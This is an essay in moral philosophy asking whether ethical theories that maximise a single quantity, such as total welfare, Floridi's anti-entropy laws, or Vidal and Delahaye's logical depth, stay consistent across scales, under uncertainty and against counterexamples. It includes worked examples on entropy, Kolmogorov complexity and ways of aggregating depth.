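# Ethical objectives that maximise one quantity: are they consistent across scales and against counterexamples?

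## What it means to maximise one quantity, and what consistency requires

A single-quantity objective ranks outcomes only by how much of one quantity they contain. The best-known example is classical utilitarianism, which uses total welfare, the sum of how well each affected being fares. Other writers have used free energy, information or complexity instead. In *Universal Ethics*, for instance, Vidal and Delahaye propose organised complexity, meaning structure that takes long computation to produce.

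An ethical rule that maximises one quantity has an obvious appeal, because it puts health and art on the same scale and so turns a hard choice between them into a measurement. It is less obvious whether the rule is consistent. Its verdicts have to agree with each other for small and enormous amounts, for part of the world and the whole of it, and for certain outcomes and gambles. Its defenders also need to answer cases where its verdict looks monstrous, and their answer must leave the rule with some content.

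### Three claims that travel together

A person who says that we should maximise welfare usually means that only welfare has value in itself (a view philosophers call monism), that more welfare is always better than less, and that one must always choose the option that contains the most.

None of these follows from the others. Someone could judge lakes by nutrient level alone and still think too much is as bad as too little, which ranks lakes in the middle highest. Someone else could care about welfare, knowledge and fairness, weigh them into an overall score, and insist on the highest score available. That person is a maximiser (an agent or theory that requires the option with the most) but not a monist. A monist who thinks more is always better may still be a satisficer (an agent or theory that accepts any option reaching a set level).

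It helps to keep the claims separate because different objections apply to different claims. Anyone who thinks a society that runs on deception is worse than an honest one with equal welfare disagrees with monism. Anyone who objects to adding ever more people whose lives are barely worth living doubts that more is always better. The complaint that morality cannot demand a person's last spare hour applies only to maximising. Rejecting monism is not a general solution, though, because the pluralist's overall score is also a single number. If that score can grow without limit, most of the puzzles about huge amounts and small probabilities still arise.

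### Quantities without limit and value without limit

"Without limit" can describe the quantity or the value of having it. Suppose an outcome contains *q* units of the good thing, and *q* can be as large as you like. One theory sets the outcome's value at *v* = *q*. Another sets it at *v* = 1 − 2<sup>−*q*</sup>, so the first unit is worth a half, the next a quarter, and the next an eighth. On both theories, a hundred units are better than ninety-nine. But value is unbounded only on the first, where for any outcome and any amount you name, some possible outcome is better by at least that amount. On the second, the total value never reaches 1.

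The two theories rank sure outcomes identically but can rank gambles differently. Suppose the options are one unit for certain or a 1% chance of a thousand units and otherwise nothing. With *v* = *q*, the gamble is better, because it is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 on average and the sure unit is worth 1. With the bounded formula, the sure unit is better, because it is worth 0.5 and the gamble is worth just under 0.01 on average. The principle that more is always better therefore does not determine how much to risk for more.

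A bounded quantity can also have unbounded value. A machine's reliability *q* stays below 100%, but one could value it at 1/(1 − *q*), which grows without limit as *q* approaches 1. Anyone who gives even a small probability to the physical universe being infinite still has to rank gambles that include that case, so the fact that the universe is probably finite doesn't settle much.

### Four tests

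The word "consistent" covers several demands, and an objective can meet some and fail others.

The mildest requirement is that the ranking contains no cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then someone willing to pay a little for each improvement would keep paying to go round the same three outcomes. An objective that gives every outcome one finite number meets this requirement, because ranking by size cannot produce a cycle. Failures arise when outcomes have no finite number, as when two outcomes both contain an infinite total, or when the measure changes between comparisons.

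An objective should also stay coherent under uncertainty. Real choices are between prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The usual rule values a prospect by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Under any rule, the ranking of prospects should also be free of cycles, and a prospect that turns out better in every possible case should not rank lower. These requirements are hard to meet when value is unbounded. The standard example is the St Petersburg prospect, a gamble with infinite expected value.

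Consistency also requires that verdicts on the parts fit the verdict on the whole. This looks easy for welfare, since a total is a sum, but it is not easy for complexity. *Concept and Definition of Complexity* (Standish, 2018) contrasts complexity with length. Five centimetres divide into five pieces of one centimetre, but cutting an object in half does not leave two objects with half the complexity each. In *Complexity in the Universe*, the IBM physicist Charles Bennett gives the example of a bottle of sterile nutrient into which someone drops a single bacterium. One bacterium seems much more complex than none, and only slightly less complex than the bottle full of descendants that soon follows. If each new cell is judged on its own, every division is a large gain, but if the bottle is judged as a whole, almost nothing is gained after the first cell. Both calculations are correct, so anyone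 stating the objective has to specify which one counts.

Separability is the related principle that parts of the world unaffected by a choice should not affect which option is better. Maximising a non-additive quantity can conflict with this principle, because the worth of a new cell then depends on what else is already in the bottle.

Scale, the level at which someone measures the quantity, can refer to part and whole, to amount, or to time. Amount matters because a verdict that seems right for ten units may seem absurd for a trillion. Time matters too. Bennett's essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) describes a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour by a fixed rule, which starts from a simple pattern and grows more and more intricate. After an enormously long time, it decays into something as uninteresting as noise. Starting it would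 therefore count as a success if intricacy were measured over a short period, but not if it were measured at the very end.

The remaining test is whether an objective's verdicts match considered moral judgements, meaning the judgements people keep after thinking calmly about a case. An objective can fail this test without contradicting itself. The rule "only height matters, so the best world is the one with the most total height" is ridiculous but self-consistent. It conflicts with beliefs from outside the rule, which its defender can always drop, and a contradiction arises only if the defender keeps them. The conflict is still evidence against the rule, often the best there is, since there are few other data to test a theory of value against. Defenders who count a theory's agreement with ordinary values in its favour, as Vidal and Delahaye do, have less room to dismiss the disagreements.

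### Zeros, coin flips and the digits of pi

How to measure welfare is an old problem for objectives that maximise it. Objectives that maximise information or complexity can use exact mathematical definitions, but there are several, and which objects have the most depends on the definition used.

Shannon entropy is the average number of bits needed to record the outcome of a random source. As Standish explains, a message of probability *p* carries −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so unlikely messages carry more. Averaging over all the messages a source might produce gives

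*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per flip, because its flips are easier to predict.

Kolmogorov complexity is defined for a single object, without reference to a source. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object on a fixed universal computer, meaning a machine that can run any program. Switching to another universal computer changes this length by at most a constant, which hardly matters for long strings. Logical depth, which Bennett introduced in 1988, is the time that a shortest or nearly shortest program takes to output the object.

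Three example sequences are a million zeros, a million flips of a fair coin written as zeros and ones, and the first million decimal digits of pi.

| | Million zeros | Million coin flips | Million digits of pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 0 bits, if the source always gives 0 | 1,000,000 bits | 0 bits if the source is a program computing pi; about 3.3 million if it is ten equally likely digits |
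| Kolmogorov complexity | a short loop | almost certainly about 1,000,000 bits | a short program |
| Logical depth | little more than the time to print | little more than the time to print | the time to compute the digits, unless a faster short program exists |

The entropy of pi's digits has two values because entropy belongs to the source, and the source can't be determined from the string alone. Kolmogorov complexity has no such ambiguity. A program that prints the zeros needs only a loop and the number of repetitions, which takes at most about 20 bits. A program for pi needs the same number and a routine for computing digits. For the coin flips, there is almost never a program shorter than one that quotes them in full. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) reprints Bennett's counting argument that at most a fraction 2<sup>−*k*</sup> of strings can be shortened by *k* bits, so fewer than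 one sequence of flips in a million has a program 20 or more bits shorter than itself.

Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are different quantities, but both measure randomness. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* states that the entropy of a source differs from the average Kolmogorov complexity of its outputs by at most the number of bits needed to describe the source well. Maximising either one would therefore favour filling the world with random noise.

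Depth ranks strings differently. Any program has to write its output, so the depth of a string is at least its length (*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, 2011), and what matters is the time needed beyond that. A string of zeros needs almost no extra time because the loop that prints it is fast, and a string of coin flips needs almost none because the program merely copies it out. A string can also be half orderly and half random and still be shallow. Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, gives the example of a sequence that alternates zeros with random bits. Pi is the standard example of a deep string. Vidal and Delahaye state without qualification that its first million digits have a large depth, but Bennett says only that the second million have "the possibility of being deep", because nobody has ruled out a short program that produces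 them quickly.

Bennett's 1988 paper, which *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes at length, gives a reason to treat running time as a kind of worth. It proposes depth as "a formal measure of value" for messages. His example is an almanac giving the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. The almanac holds no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the labour of calculating the later positions. This explains well why someone might pay for an almanac, but it concerns usefulness to a reader. The claim that deep things are good in themselves needs a further argument.

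### Bennett's definition and its tolerance

Bennett rejected the obvious definition of depth, the running time of the shortest program, as too fragile. Suppose the shortest program for a string is 1,000 bits long and runs for a trillion steps, while another program of 1,003 bits produces the same string in a thousand steps. Changing the computer can alter the difference in length by more than three bits, so the fast program might be the shortest on another machine. Whether the string was deep or shallow would then depend on an arbitrary choice of computer.

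So Bennett admits programs that are nearly shortest. In the simple version, one fixes a tolerance of *s* bits, considers every program at most *s* bits longer than the shortest, and takes the fastest of them. That still ignores how many programs there are. Bennett held that 2<sup>*k*</sup> different programs of *n* + *k* bits should carry the same weight as one program of *n* bits, since a computer fed random input is as likely to hit on one of the former as on the latter. His final definition is

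*D<sub>s</sub>*(*x*) = min { *T*(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* and |*p*| − |*p*\*| < *s* }.

Here *U* is the universal computer, *T*(*p*) is the running time of program *p*, |*p*| is its length, and *p*\* is the shortest program that outputs *p*. The depth of *x* is the least time in which any program can produce *x*, excluding programs that can be compressed by *s* bits or more. Bennett thinks of programs as rival explanations of how the object arose. A compressible program is an explanation that contains ad hoc assumptions, and an object is deep if every quick explanation of it contains at least *s* bits of them. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) still uses the idea, measuring the least work required when the input may exceed the shortest description by a set margin.

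The tolerance removes one fragility, but a string's depth can still change greatly when the tolerance changes slightly. Antunes, Souto and Teixeira, in *Robustness of Logical Depth*, prove that for every large enough length *n* there is a string whose depth is at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps at one tolerance and only about *n* log *n* steps at a tolerance a constant number of bits larger. At *n* = 1,000, the depth would fall from at least a 302-digit number of steps to roughly ten thousand. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, find sequences of strings whose depth grows faster than every computable function at one tolerance but is computable when the tolerance is one bit larger.

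These proofs concern special strings and don't establish whether books or genomes behave the same way. They still matter for anyone who wants to rank things by depth, because such a string ranks above nearly everything at one tolerance and alongside sequences of coin flips at a slightly larger one. Someone who changed the tolerance between comparisons could end up ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. The tolerance therefore has to be fixed in advance, but the definition doesn't specify a value. Bennett treats it like a confidence level in statistics, to be set conservatively.

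Two strings can also be shallow separately but deep together. Bennett takes a deep string *x* and a random string *r* of the same length, and forms a third string *y* that has 0 wherever they agree and 1 wherever they differ. Each of *r* and *y* is almost certainly shallow on its own, like any sequence of coin flips, but the pair is deep because anyone with both can quickly recover *x*. Erasing *r* therefore destroys almost no depth when *r* is considered alone, but nearly all the depth of the pair.

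Finally, the measures have very different upper limits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a million-bit string cannot go much above a million bits, so somebody maximising it with a fixed amount of storage soon reaches the limit. The depth of such a string is also limited, but Antunes and colleagues show that this limit grows faster than any computable function of the string's length. The limit for physical systems is lower. For a system with *N* independent parts, Bennett puts the longest relevant time at around 2<sup>*N*</sup> steps, and adds that nobody has proved that physical systems can reach depths of that order.

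### What no computer can calculate

Shannon entropy is easy to calculate from the probabilities, but no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Suppose one could. Then a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. That longer program would still be far shorter than a billion bits, so it would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

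One can always show that a string is simple by exhibiting a short program that prints it. One cannot in general show that a string is random, because some short program that is still running may eventually print it, and no general method can tell which programs will ever stop. A similar limit applies to depth. According to *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, one can prove that an object is deep, though this takes exponential effort, but not that it is shallow.

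None of this makes an objective inconsistent. Every string has a definite Kolmogorov complexity, and a definite depth once the computer and tolerance are fixed, whether or not anyone can find them. A ranking by those numbers has no cycles. General results about processes can also be proved. For example, coin tossing provably yields random sequences with high probability, even though nobody can certify that a particular sequence of flips is random.

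The difficulty arises when someone has to act on the objective. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025) lists Kolmogorov complexity as requiring practical approximations and depth as difficult to approximate at all. People usually approximate Kolmogorov complexity by compressing a file with ordinary software and measuring its size. Such software finds no repetition to exploit in the digits of pi, so it compresses them no better than rolls of a ten-sided die, even though a short program can generate them. An agent that maximised compressed file size would therefore be pursuing a different quantity from the one in the theory, and passing the four tests with one quantity would not guarantee passing them with the other.

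## Theories that make information or complexity the measure of good

In *Der energetische Imperativ* (1912), the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald offered a rule for all conduct: waste no energy, but put it to use. Vidal and Delahaye list the book under thermoethics, whose followers try to make the most of free energy (the energy available to do work) and to avoid needless waste and disorder.

Free energy is awkward to maximise because in an isolated system it can only decrease. The best anyone can do is use it well, and Ostwald's rule doesn't specify what it should be used to produce. An efficient hospital and an efficient arms factory both satisfy the rule. Information and complexity are two candidates for what the energy should produce.

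### Floridi's four laws

Many environmental philosophers hold that every living thing has some claim to respect. In *Information Ethics, Its Nature and Scope* (2006), the philosopher Luciano Floridi extends this claim to everything that exists, including stones, paintings and vanished civilisations. He treats each thing as an informational object, a bundle of data that determines what it is, together with the operations that determine how it behaves. All these objects make up the infosphere. In his view, each has at least a minimal claim to exist and flourish, though other claims can override it.

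Floridi calls the opposite of flourishing "entropy", by which he means any destruction, corruption, pollution or depletion of informational objects. His four laws, which he numbers from zero, come to this:

0. Do not cause entropy in the infosphere.
1. Prevent entropy in the infosphere.
2. Remove entropy from the infosphere.
3. Promote the flourishing of informational entities and of the whole infosphere, by preserving, cultivating and enriching their properties.

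This looks like an instruction to minimise one quantity, which is the same as maximising its negative. Some of Floridi's writing supports that reading. He measures an agent's duty by what the agent contributes to the growth of the infosphere. The 1999 wording of law 3, which Rafael Capurro (2008) quotes in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, called for more, better and more varied information. Floridi and Sanders (1999), in *Entropy as Evil in Information Ethics*, defined evil actions as those that increase an "entropy ordering".

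Floridi's rules for praise and blame don't fit a maximiser. He blames people more for breaking a lower-numbered law, so causing entropy is worse than failing to remove it. A maximiser would treat a loss you cause and an equal loss you fail to repair as equally bad. To earn praise, an agent has to satisfy law 0, which forbids causing entropy, and any one of the other three laws. Floridi says that the sum of the effects doesn't decide whether the agent earns it. Someone who restores one painting without harming anything therefore qualifies for praise, as does someone who restores a thousand.

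Floridi does allow some adding up of gains and losses. He says that most of the actions we call good cause some entropy, and that we approve of them because they leave the infosphere better off overall. He gives no method for working out that balance, and an ordering of states may not provide one, since it can rank one state above another without measuring the difference. When critics complained that his ethics demands too much, he denied that fighting entropy is "the ultimate benchmark for any moral evaluation". His injunction is to respect and take care of all entities for their own sake, "if you can".

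Floridi's information ethics is closer to a presumption against destroying things than to a single-quantity objective. It therefore avoids most of the puzzles about enormous amounts, but two people who accept its four laws can disagree about almost any hard case and have no measurement that would settle it.

In a related objection, the philosopher Philip Brey argued that Floridi's theory makes a human being as valuable as a vat of toxic waste. Floridi (2008), in *Information Ethics*, replied that everything can have some value without having the same value, just as all physical things have a size but not the same size. He added that destroying some things can even be a duty, as culling is in environmental ethics. This answers the charge that the theory values everything equally. But we can measure the sizes of physical things, and the four laws give no way to compare the value of a person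 with that of a vat.

### Junk mail and the meaning of entropy

Capurro took "entropy" in its scientific sense and argued that Floridi's laws were impossible to obey, because computers use energy and end up as waste, and people die. Deleting junk mail also destroys information, and by the figures he cites, junk made up over 40 billion of the nearly 97 billion emails sent each day in 2007. Floridi replied that he had been explaining since 1999 that by entropy he meant "Non-Being, or Nothingness", not the physicists' concept or Shannon's.

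That answers the objection from physics but is less help with the one about junk mail. On Floridi's account, a junk message has some claim to go on existing because it exists, and deleting it destroys it. He can say that other claims override this one, and surely they do. The decision then rests on a judgement about the infosphere as a whole, which the word "entropy" doesn't help people make. Capurro replied that a word so closely tied to science was bound to mislead, which seems fair.

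Another of Capurro's objections would apply to every theory in this section. He thinks that things have no value in themselves but acquire it from the people who evaluate them, who are themselves beyond price. Floridi answers that evaluating may mean recognising a value that is already there, and he asks whether a person whom nobody valued would have none. This is an odd example, because Capurro already exempts people. A stone that nobody valued would be a better test, since opinions differ on whether it would have value. Whoever is right, a ranking of the world by information could still be perfectly consistent, but they disagree about whether it would rank things by value.

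The computer scientist Pieter Adriaans criticised, on mathematical grounds, Floridi's theory of semantic information, meaning well-formed, meaningful and true data. Vidal and Delahaye cite him for the complaint that such a concept is vague. Floridi (2010), in *The Philosophy of Information as a Conceptual Framework*, compares Adriaans to someone who hopes to understand football through Newtonian physics. Every match obeys Newton's laws, but they don't explain the strategy. He says the mathematical theory of information is likewise necessary but not sufficient for a philosophy of information.

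Adriaans's criticism doesn't apply directly to Floridi's ethics, which is about informational objects, including things like stones that aren't meaningful or true. But Floridi's answer suggests why nobody should expect a formula from him, since a number of bits won't capture what matters about the infosphere if mathematics can't capture what matters about information.

### Why Vidal and Delahaye chose depth

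Vidal and Delahaye want a purely mathematical notion that makes no reference to meaning or minds, which Floridi declines to give. They hope a robot or an extraterrestrial could use it as well as a human could.

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures complexity by the rate at which energy flows through a system, divided by its mass. This works for galaxies, planets and societies, but no energy flows through a painting, so a painting would have zero complexity. Energy is also a poor guide to how much computing goes on, because the number of computations a machine can perform with a given amount of energy has doubled about every eighteen months since the 1960s. And intricate patterns grow in John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, even though energy plays no part in it.

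Another energy measure, emergy (with an "m"), counts the solar energy that went into making a thing. Vidal and Delahaye object that an aluminium ingot takes a great deal of energy to produce but is not especially complex. These objections are good reasons to think that energy doesn't measure complexity, but they don't show that complexity is what we should value, and a follower of Ostwald could accept them all.

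Vidal and Delahaye reject Kolmogorov complexity because it is highest for random strings. They instead use logical depth, which they define as the running time of the shortest program, but Bennett rejected that definition as too fragile. They could adopt his final definition without changing the rest of their ethics, but they would then have to choose a tolerance.

They acknowledge that the definition contains two value judgements. The first is the scientist's preference for short explanations over long ones. The second is that an object has more value the harder it would be to rebuild, and nearly all of the definition's ethical content comes from this judgement.

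Vidal and Delahaye say that the blockchain, Bitcoin's public record of payments, has great logical depth, and they offer it as a concrete link between depth and intrinsic value. Extending that record takes a huge amount of computation, largely to make forgery difficult. If an ingot isn't complex merely because it took a lot of energy to make, it's hard to see why a ledger should be good in itself because it took a lot of computing.

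### Preserve, augment, promote

Their ethics has three imperatives: to preserve organised complexity, to augment it, and to promote "recursively" whatever preserves and augments it.

The first two rest on Bennett's slow growth law, a theorem that a fast process can turn a shallow object into a deep one only with low probability. Suppose that a fast program produces *x*, and that another short, fast program turns *x* into *y*. Running one after the other produces *y* quickly, so *y* is also shallow, allowing for a small change in the tolerance. Copying can produce a deep object quickly only because it starts from one that is already deep.

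Vidal and Delahaye overstate what this theorem shows when they say that it could have refuted spontaneous generation, the old belief that living things arise from lifeless matter within days, before anyone did an experiment. The theorem sets a limit in steps of computation. To convert that limit into days, one would need to know a microbe's logical depth and how many steps a flask of broth can carry out in a day.

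Still, the law explains why preserving comes first. A fire can destroy in an hour what took centuries to make, and without a copy it can't be restored quickly. Vidal and Delahaye apply the imperative to endangered species, old buildings and computer files. They also want to keep things that have no present use, because a use may appear later. Mathematicians worked out non-Euclidean geometry long before Einstein needed it. They accept that losing one of a hundred copies of a book matters less than losing the last one, and that keeping a thing's function is sometimes enough, as when newer computers replaced those built from vacuum tubes.

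The second imperative is to create new complexity on top of the old. This would require a figure for the whole world, and Vidal and Delahaye describe five ways to combine the depths of its parts but do not choose between them. They therefore do not yet have a single quantity for outcomes, although they have one measure for objects.

They explain the third imperative with examples at successive levels. A mathematician who proves a theorem creates complexity directly, at level 0. Publishing the theorem in a book is level 1, because it makes the theorem less likely to be lost. Founding a library is level 2, and helping a government raise taxes for libraries is level 3. A library's alarm system has little depth of its own but is valuable for what it protects. The climate and energy matter in the same way, so their account also covers Ostwald's concern with energy.

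A strict maximiser wouldn't need three imperatives, because anyone who wants as much depth as possible over all time will already protect what exists, add to it and build libraries, in whatever mixture gives the highest total. Vidal and Delahaye are open to this reading, since they say it may be "possible – and desirable" for a utilitarian to maximise the growth of organised complexity. Elsewhere they treat the imperatives as separate considerations and allow that preserving may sometimes matter less than the other two, though they don't say how much less.

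### The values they recover

Vidal and Delahaye derive many familiar values from these imperatives. Killing a person is bad because each person is a unique product of genes, learning and experience, with a depth that is "clearly very high" even if nobody can measure it precisely. Animals and plants deserve protection too, and members of an endangered species deserve more because their complexity would be impossible to recover once lost. Symphonies and scientific theories are valuable for their rich structure and the work that went into them.

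Theories that make complexity the measure of good value happiness only as a means. Pleasure and pain evolved to keep organisms alive, and happy people tend to develop themselves and their relationships, so happiness helps to preserve and build complexity. Under such a theory, happiness that did neither would have no value.

Much of this depends on how deep things are, which nobody has estimated. A human being is plausibly deep, but a long history isn't enough to prove it, since a pebble may be shallow even though its matter is billions of years old.

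Some of the derivations also change the object being measured. Minimalist art is a problem for a theory that values structure, because a plain white canvas has so little of it. Vidal and Delahaye reply that the work's computational content may lie in the new relations it creates with the world. That may be right, but the theory has no rule for where an object ends, so if a canvas's relations to the world count, an ingot's could count too. Vidal and Delahaye acknowledge a similar problem with time, since a person's history could start at birth, at the origin of life or at the origin of the universe.

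### Prime numbers and equal rights

In two places Vidal and Delahaye reach a sensible verdict that their measure doesn't deliver.

The smaller case concerns the long printed tables of primes that nineteenth-century mathematicians laboured over. Vidal and Delahaye think it was right to keep these tables then and is right to delete them now, because a modern computer can regenerate the numbers quickly. Yet they give the string of primes as an example of a deep object, and depth doesn't change when somebody builds a faster machine or finds a better algorithm. If a short, fast program for the primes exists, it existed mathematically in 1850 too, and the tables were never as deep as they seemed. If none exists, the tables are as deep as ever. Only the effort needed to replace them has changed, and that affects their usefulness rather than their depth.

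Vidal and Delahaye admit that a strict application of their ethics would "at first sight" assign more value to a genius than to an average person. They reject this result, writing that we generally assume all human lives have equal value and that denying this would create serious social and political difficulties. So they propose equal rights for everyone, which they think fits best with democracy and therefore with the efficiency of society as a whole.

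One reading is that equal rights help a society produce more complexity, so anyone who cares only about complexity should support them. This keeps the objective intact, but equality then depends on an empirical claim for which they give no evidence here. If a caste system turned out to produce more complexity, the objective would no longer support equal rights. Even with equal rights, the genius would still be *worth* more. Equal rights would be a wise policy for people of unequal value, which isn't what most people mean when they say that all lives have equal value.

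On the other reading, equality matters whatever its effect on complexity. This view is far more attractive, but it no longer maximises a single quantity, because something other than depth also helps determine which outcomes are better. The passage supports both readings because it appeals both to what we generally assume and to efficiency.

The exception is also selective. Vidal and Delahaye welcome the result that a member of a rare species deserves more care than a member of a common one. The same reasoning would seem to give a member of a small, isolated people more weight than a citizen of a large country, which equal rights rule out. The definition of depth doesn't explain why rarity should count among animals but not among humans.

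### Later proposals

Other writers have since proposed replacements for entropy or depth. *Complex-Information Ethics Theory*, written for scholars of "big history" (the history of the universe from its beginning), directs moral agents to perpetuate and enhance "net positive deep informational artifacts and processes". It gives intrinsic value to complex systems, except those that damage the wider "complexity landscape". The exception is sensible because a complex virus can wipe out a species. But "net positive" implies a subtraction, and the directive doesn't specify a unit for it.

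Complex specified information is an improbable arrangement of parts that meets independently set requirements and so performs a function, as the parts of an aeroplane do. One can quantify the improbability if one can list the possible arrangements, which is easier for letters on a page than for organisms. A person who values truth and beauty could also value such arrangements for their function and rarity, without thinking that the world should contain as many of them as possible.

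In *Od entropie k dynamické komplexitě* (2020), the Czech information scientist Michal Černý wants to keep Floridi's project but change the quantity it uses. Shannon's entropy is highest when all the states of a system are equally likely, and zero when only one state is possible. Černý argues that a world of zero entropy would therefore allow no choice or change. This is a good objection to minimising Shannon's entropy, but less clearly an objection to Floridi, who says he does not mean entropy in that sense and tells people to enrich the world as well as protect it.

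Černý would instead increase "dynamic complexity", the number of links between pieces of information in a system at a given moment, divided by the system's volume. Learning raises it because a pupil who understands a subject connects facts that were separate. This comes closer to a measurable quantity, but Černý does not settle exactly how to measure it, including whether "volume" means physical space, the number of agents that process information, or something else. Černý expects immigrants to raise dynamic complexity by making new and surprising connections. But if volume is the number of agents, a newcomer with fewer links than average lowers it, even while adding to the total number of links.

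Alex Heyman (2021), in *Information Utilitarianism*, is the most explicit maximiser among these later writers. Heyman worries that a superintelligent machine maximising total happiness might design one perfectly happy being living one perfectly happy life, and then fill the universe with copies. To avoid this, Heyman proposes maximising the *joint* information content of all happy experiences, meaning the information needed to describe them all together. Describing two identical experiences takes hardly more information than describing one, so a copy adds almost nothing.

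In one version Heyman simply equates the intensity of an experience with the information in it. A more cautious version keeps them apart:

value = joint information × (total intensity ÷ sum of the separate information contents).

Suppose two experiences each have an intensity of 10 and contain 100 bits. If they have nothing in common, their joint information is 200 bits and their value is 200 × 20 ÷ 200 = 20. If they are identical, their joint information is about 100 bits and their value is about 10, the same as for one alone.

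Heyman says that this function has no upper bound and suggests subtracting the joint information of all suffering. The discount for repetition then applies to suffering too, so torturing a second person in nearly the same way as the first adds very little to the amount subtracted. Heyman admits that this can be "intuitively unpalatable".

Heyman also leaves the measure of information open and uses Kolmogorov complexity only as an illustration. Under that measure, the objection that led Vidal and Delahaye to use depth would also apply here, at least to the version of the theory that equates intensity with information. Happily watching random static could be a more valuable experience than happily listening to a symphony, because the static takes more bits to describe. And since the calculation covers the whole history of the universe, the value of someone's happiness today would depend on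 whether a stranger had felt much the same thing three thousand years ago.

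## Mathematical results on parts, wholes and time

People who agree that organised complexity is good, and that logical depth measures it, can still disagree about which of two worlds contains more of it. Logical depth is defined for a single object, but a world contains many objects that change over time. Ranking worlds requires combining the depths of these objects at different times into one number, and there are several ways to do that.

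### Two libraries and five totals

Vidal and Delahaye divide the universe into components, which could be people, countries or galaxies, and list five possible goals: maximising the depth of all the components taken as a single object, the sum of their separate depths, the depth of the shallowest component, the depth of the deepest, or the product of the depths.

The depth of the whole differs from the sum of its parts' depths because parts can be copies of each other. Once a program has computed the text of a book, it can print the text twice almost as fast as once, so two identical books together are barely deeper than one. Adding their separate depths counts the same computation twice.

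Suppose one town has two libraries with identical collections, each with a depth of 10 units of computing time. Another town has two libraries with unrelated collections, whose depths are 12 and 5.

| Goal: maximise the... | Identical libraries (10 and 10) | Unrelated libraries (12 and 5) | Better town |
|---|---|---|---|
| depth of the whole | about 10 | 17 | unrelated |
| sum | 20 | 17 | identical |
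| minimum | 10 | 5 | identical |
| maximum | 10 | 12 | unrelated |
| product | 100 | 60 | identical |

Someone who wants as much organised complexity as possible therefore hasn't yet said which town is better off.

The figure of 17 for the whole assumes that unrelated computing times add, which is reasonable for a computer that has to finish one collection before it starts on the other. But Bennett points out that a parallel computer could simulate many processes at once without slowing down, so it would need only about 12 units for both collections. The unrelated libraries would still score higher, but the smaller one would contribute nothing. Adding can also underestimate the total, as with Bennett's two random-looking strings, which are shallow separately but deep as a pair.

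Rankings by the sum also depend on the choice of computer. Bennett describes a machine that needs *t*² + 4*t* + 23 steps to do what another machine does in *t*. Suppose the larger of the unrelated libraries had a depth of 14 instead of 12. On the faster machine, the identical libraries have the larger sum, 20 against 19. On the slower one, depths of 10, 14 and 5 become 163, 275 and 68, so the unrelated libraries have the larger sum, 343 against 326. Rankings by the minimum or the maximum don't change, because slowing every computation by the same rule keeps the depths in the same order.

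All these figures also assume a fixed tolerance. *On the logical depth function* (2013) shows that a string's depth never rises as the tolerance grows. For a string of *n* bits, the depth falls to around *n* log *n* steps once the tolerance slightly exceeds the number of bits that compression can save, because a program that contains the whole string and prints it is then allowed. Every library is therefore shallow if the tolerance is large enough.

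### Copies, fragments and borders

Anyone maximising the sum should copy the deepest book, because each copy adds that book's full depth and copying is much easier than writing. Enough shallow pamphlets would also outrank a great library, much as in the repugnant conclusion, where enough lives barely worth living outrank a smaller number of excellent ones. If the aim is to maximise the depth of the whole, a copy adds almost nothing directly, though it insures against loss and, as Vidal and Delahaye say, gives people access to the book, which they may build on.

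Vidal and Delahaye also observe that it is easy to be egalitarian about knowledge because people can share information, unlike oil, at negligible cost. But cheap copying makes the choice of goal matter more. Giving every town the contents of the best library would greatly increase the sum and the minimum but barely change the depth of the whole.

*What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* says that a small fragment of a large system can contain evidence of the whole system's depth. At the conference where Bennett presented *Complexity in the Universe*, somebody asked him to compare a beer-can top with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada. He answered that the palace was deeper, "but maybe not much", since both contain evidence of biological and cultural evolution. If he is right, a world that lost the Alhambra and kept its beer cans might lose very little depth.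 That would be awkward for Vidal and Delahaye, who want their ethics to protect old buildings.

Every goal on the list except the depth of the whole depends on how the whole is divided into components. Counting the identical libraries as one municipal library cuts the sum from 20 to 10, although the books stay the same. If every pebble counts as a component, the minimum stays close to zero whatever anyone does for the libraries. When the number of components changes, a ranking by the product also depends on the unit of depth. Adding a pamphlet with a depth of half a unit halves the product, but in units a thousand times smaller the same pamphlet has a depth of 500 and multiplies the product by 500.

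### "Every ethics has this problem"

Vidal and Delahaye argue that other ethical objectives leave this choice open too. Someone who wants to maximise happiness also has to decide whether to maximise the total, the average, the median or the happiness of the unhappiest person. The same goes for someone who wants people to have as much power over their lives as possible.

This is true, but a utilitarian who has settled on the total at least has a definite objective, and sharing a difficulty with other theories doesn't remove it. The difficulty is also worse for depth. The happiness of a group is normally the sum of its members' happiness, so there is no separate question about the happiness of the whole. Two people who spend identical pleasant afternoons have twice as much happiness as one, except on an unusual theory like Heyman's. Depth doesn't add up this way, so anyone who uses it has to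 decide what copies are worth, which most utilitarians never have to do.

Vidal and Delahaye say that choosing between the goals requires an applied ethics. But the choice determines which outcomes are better, so it belongs to the theory of value itself. Depth cannot settle the choice either, since all five goals start from the same measure. Someone who chooses the minimum presumably does so out of concern for equality. The resulting rule still ranks worlds by one number, but the case for that number rests partly on something other than the goodness of complexity.

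### Measuring complexity at every scale

Another approach is to measure complexity separately at each scale instead of as a single figure. The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam and several colleagues have developed this idea into what they call a complexity profile, a function that gives the amount of information in a system's behaviour at each scale. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) compares a human being with a gas made of the same atoms. The gas is more complex than the human at the smallest scale but less complex at larger ones.

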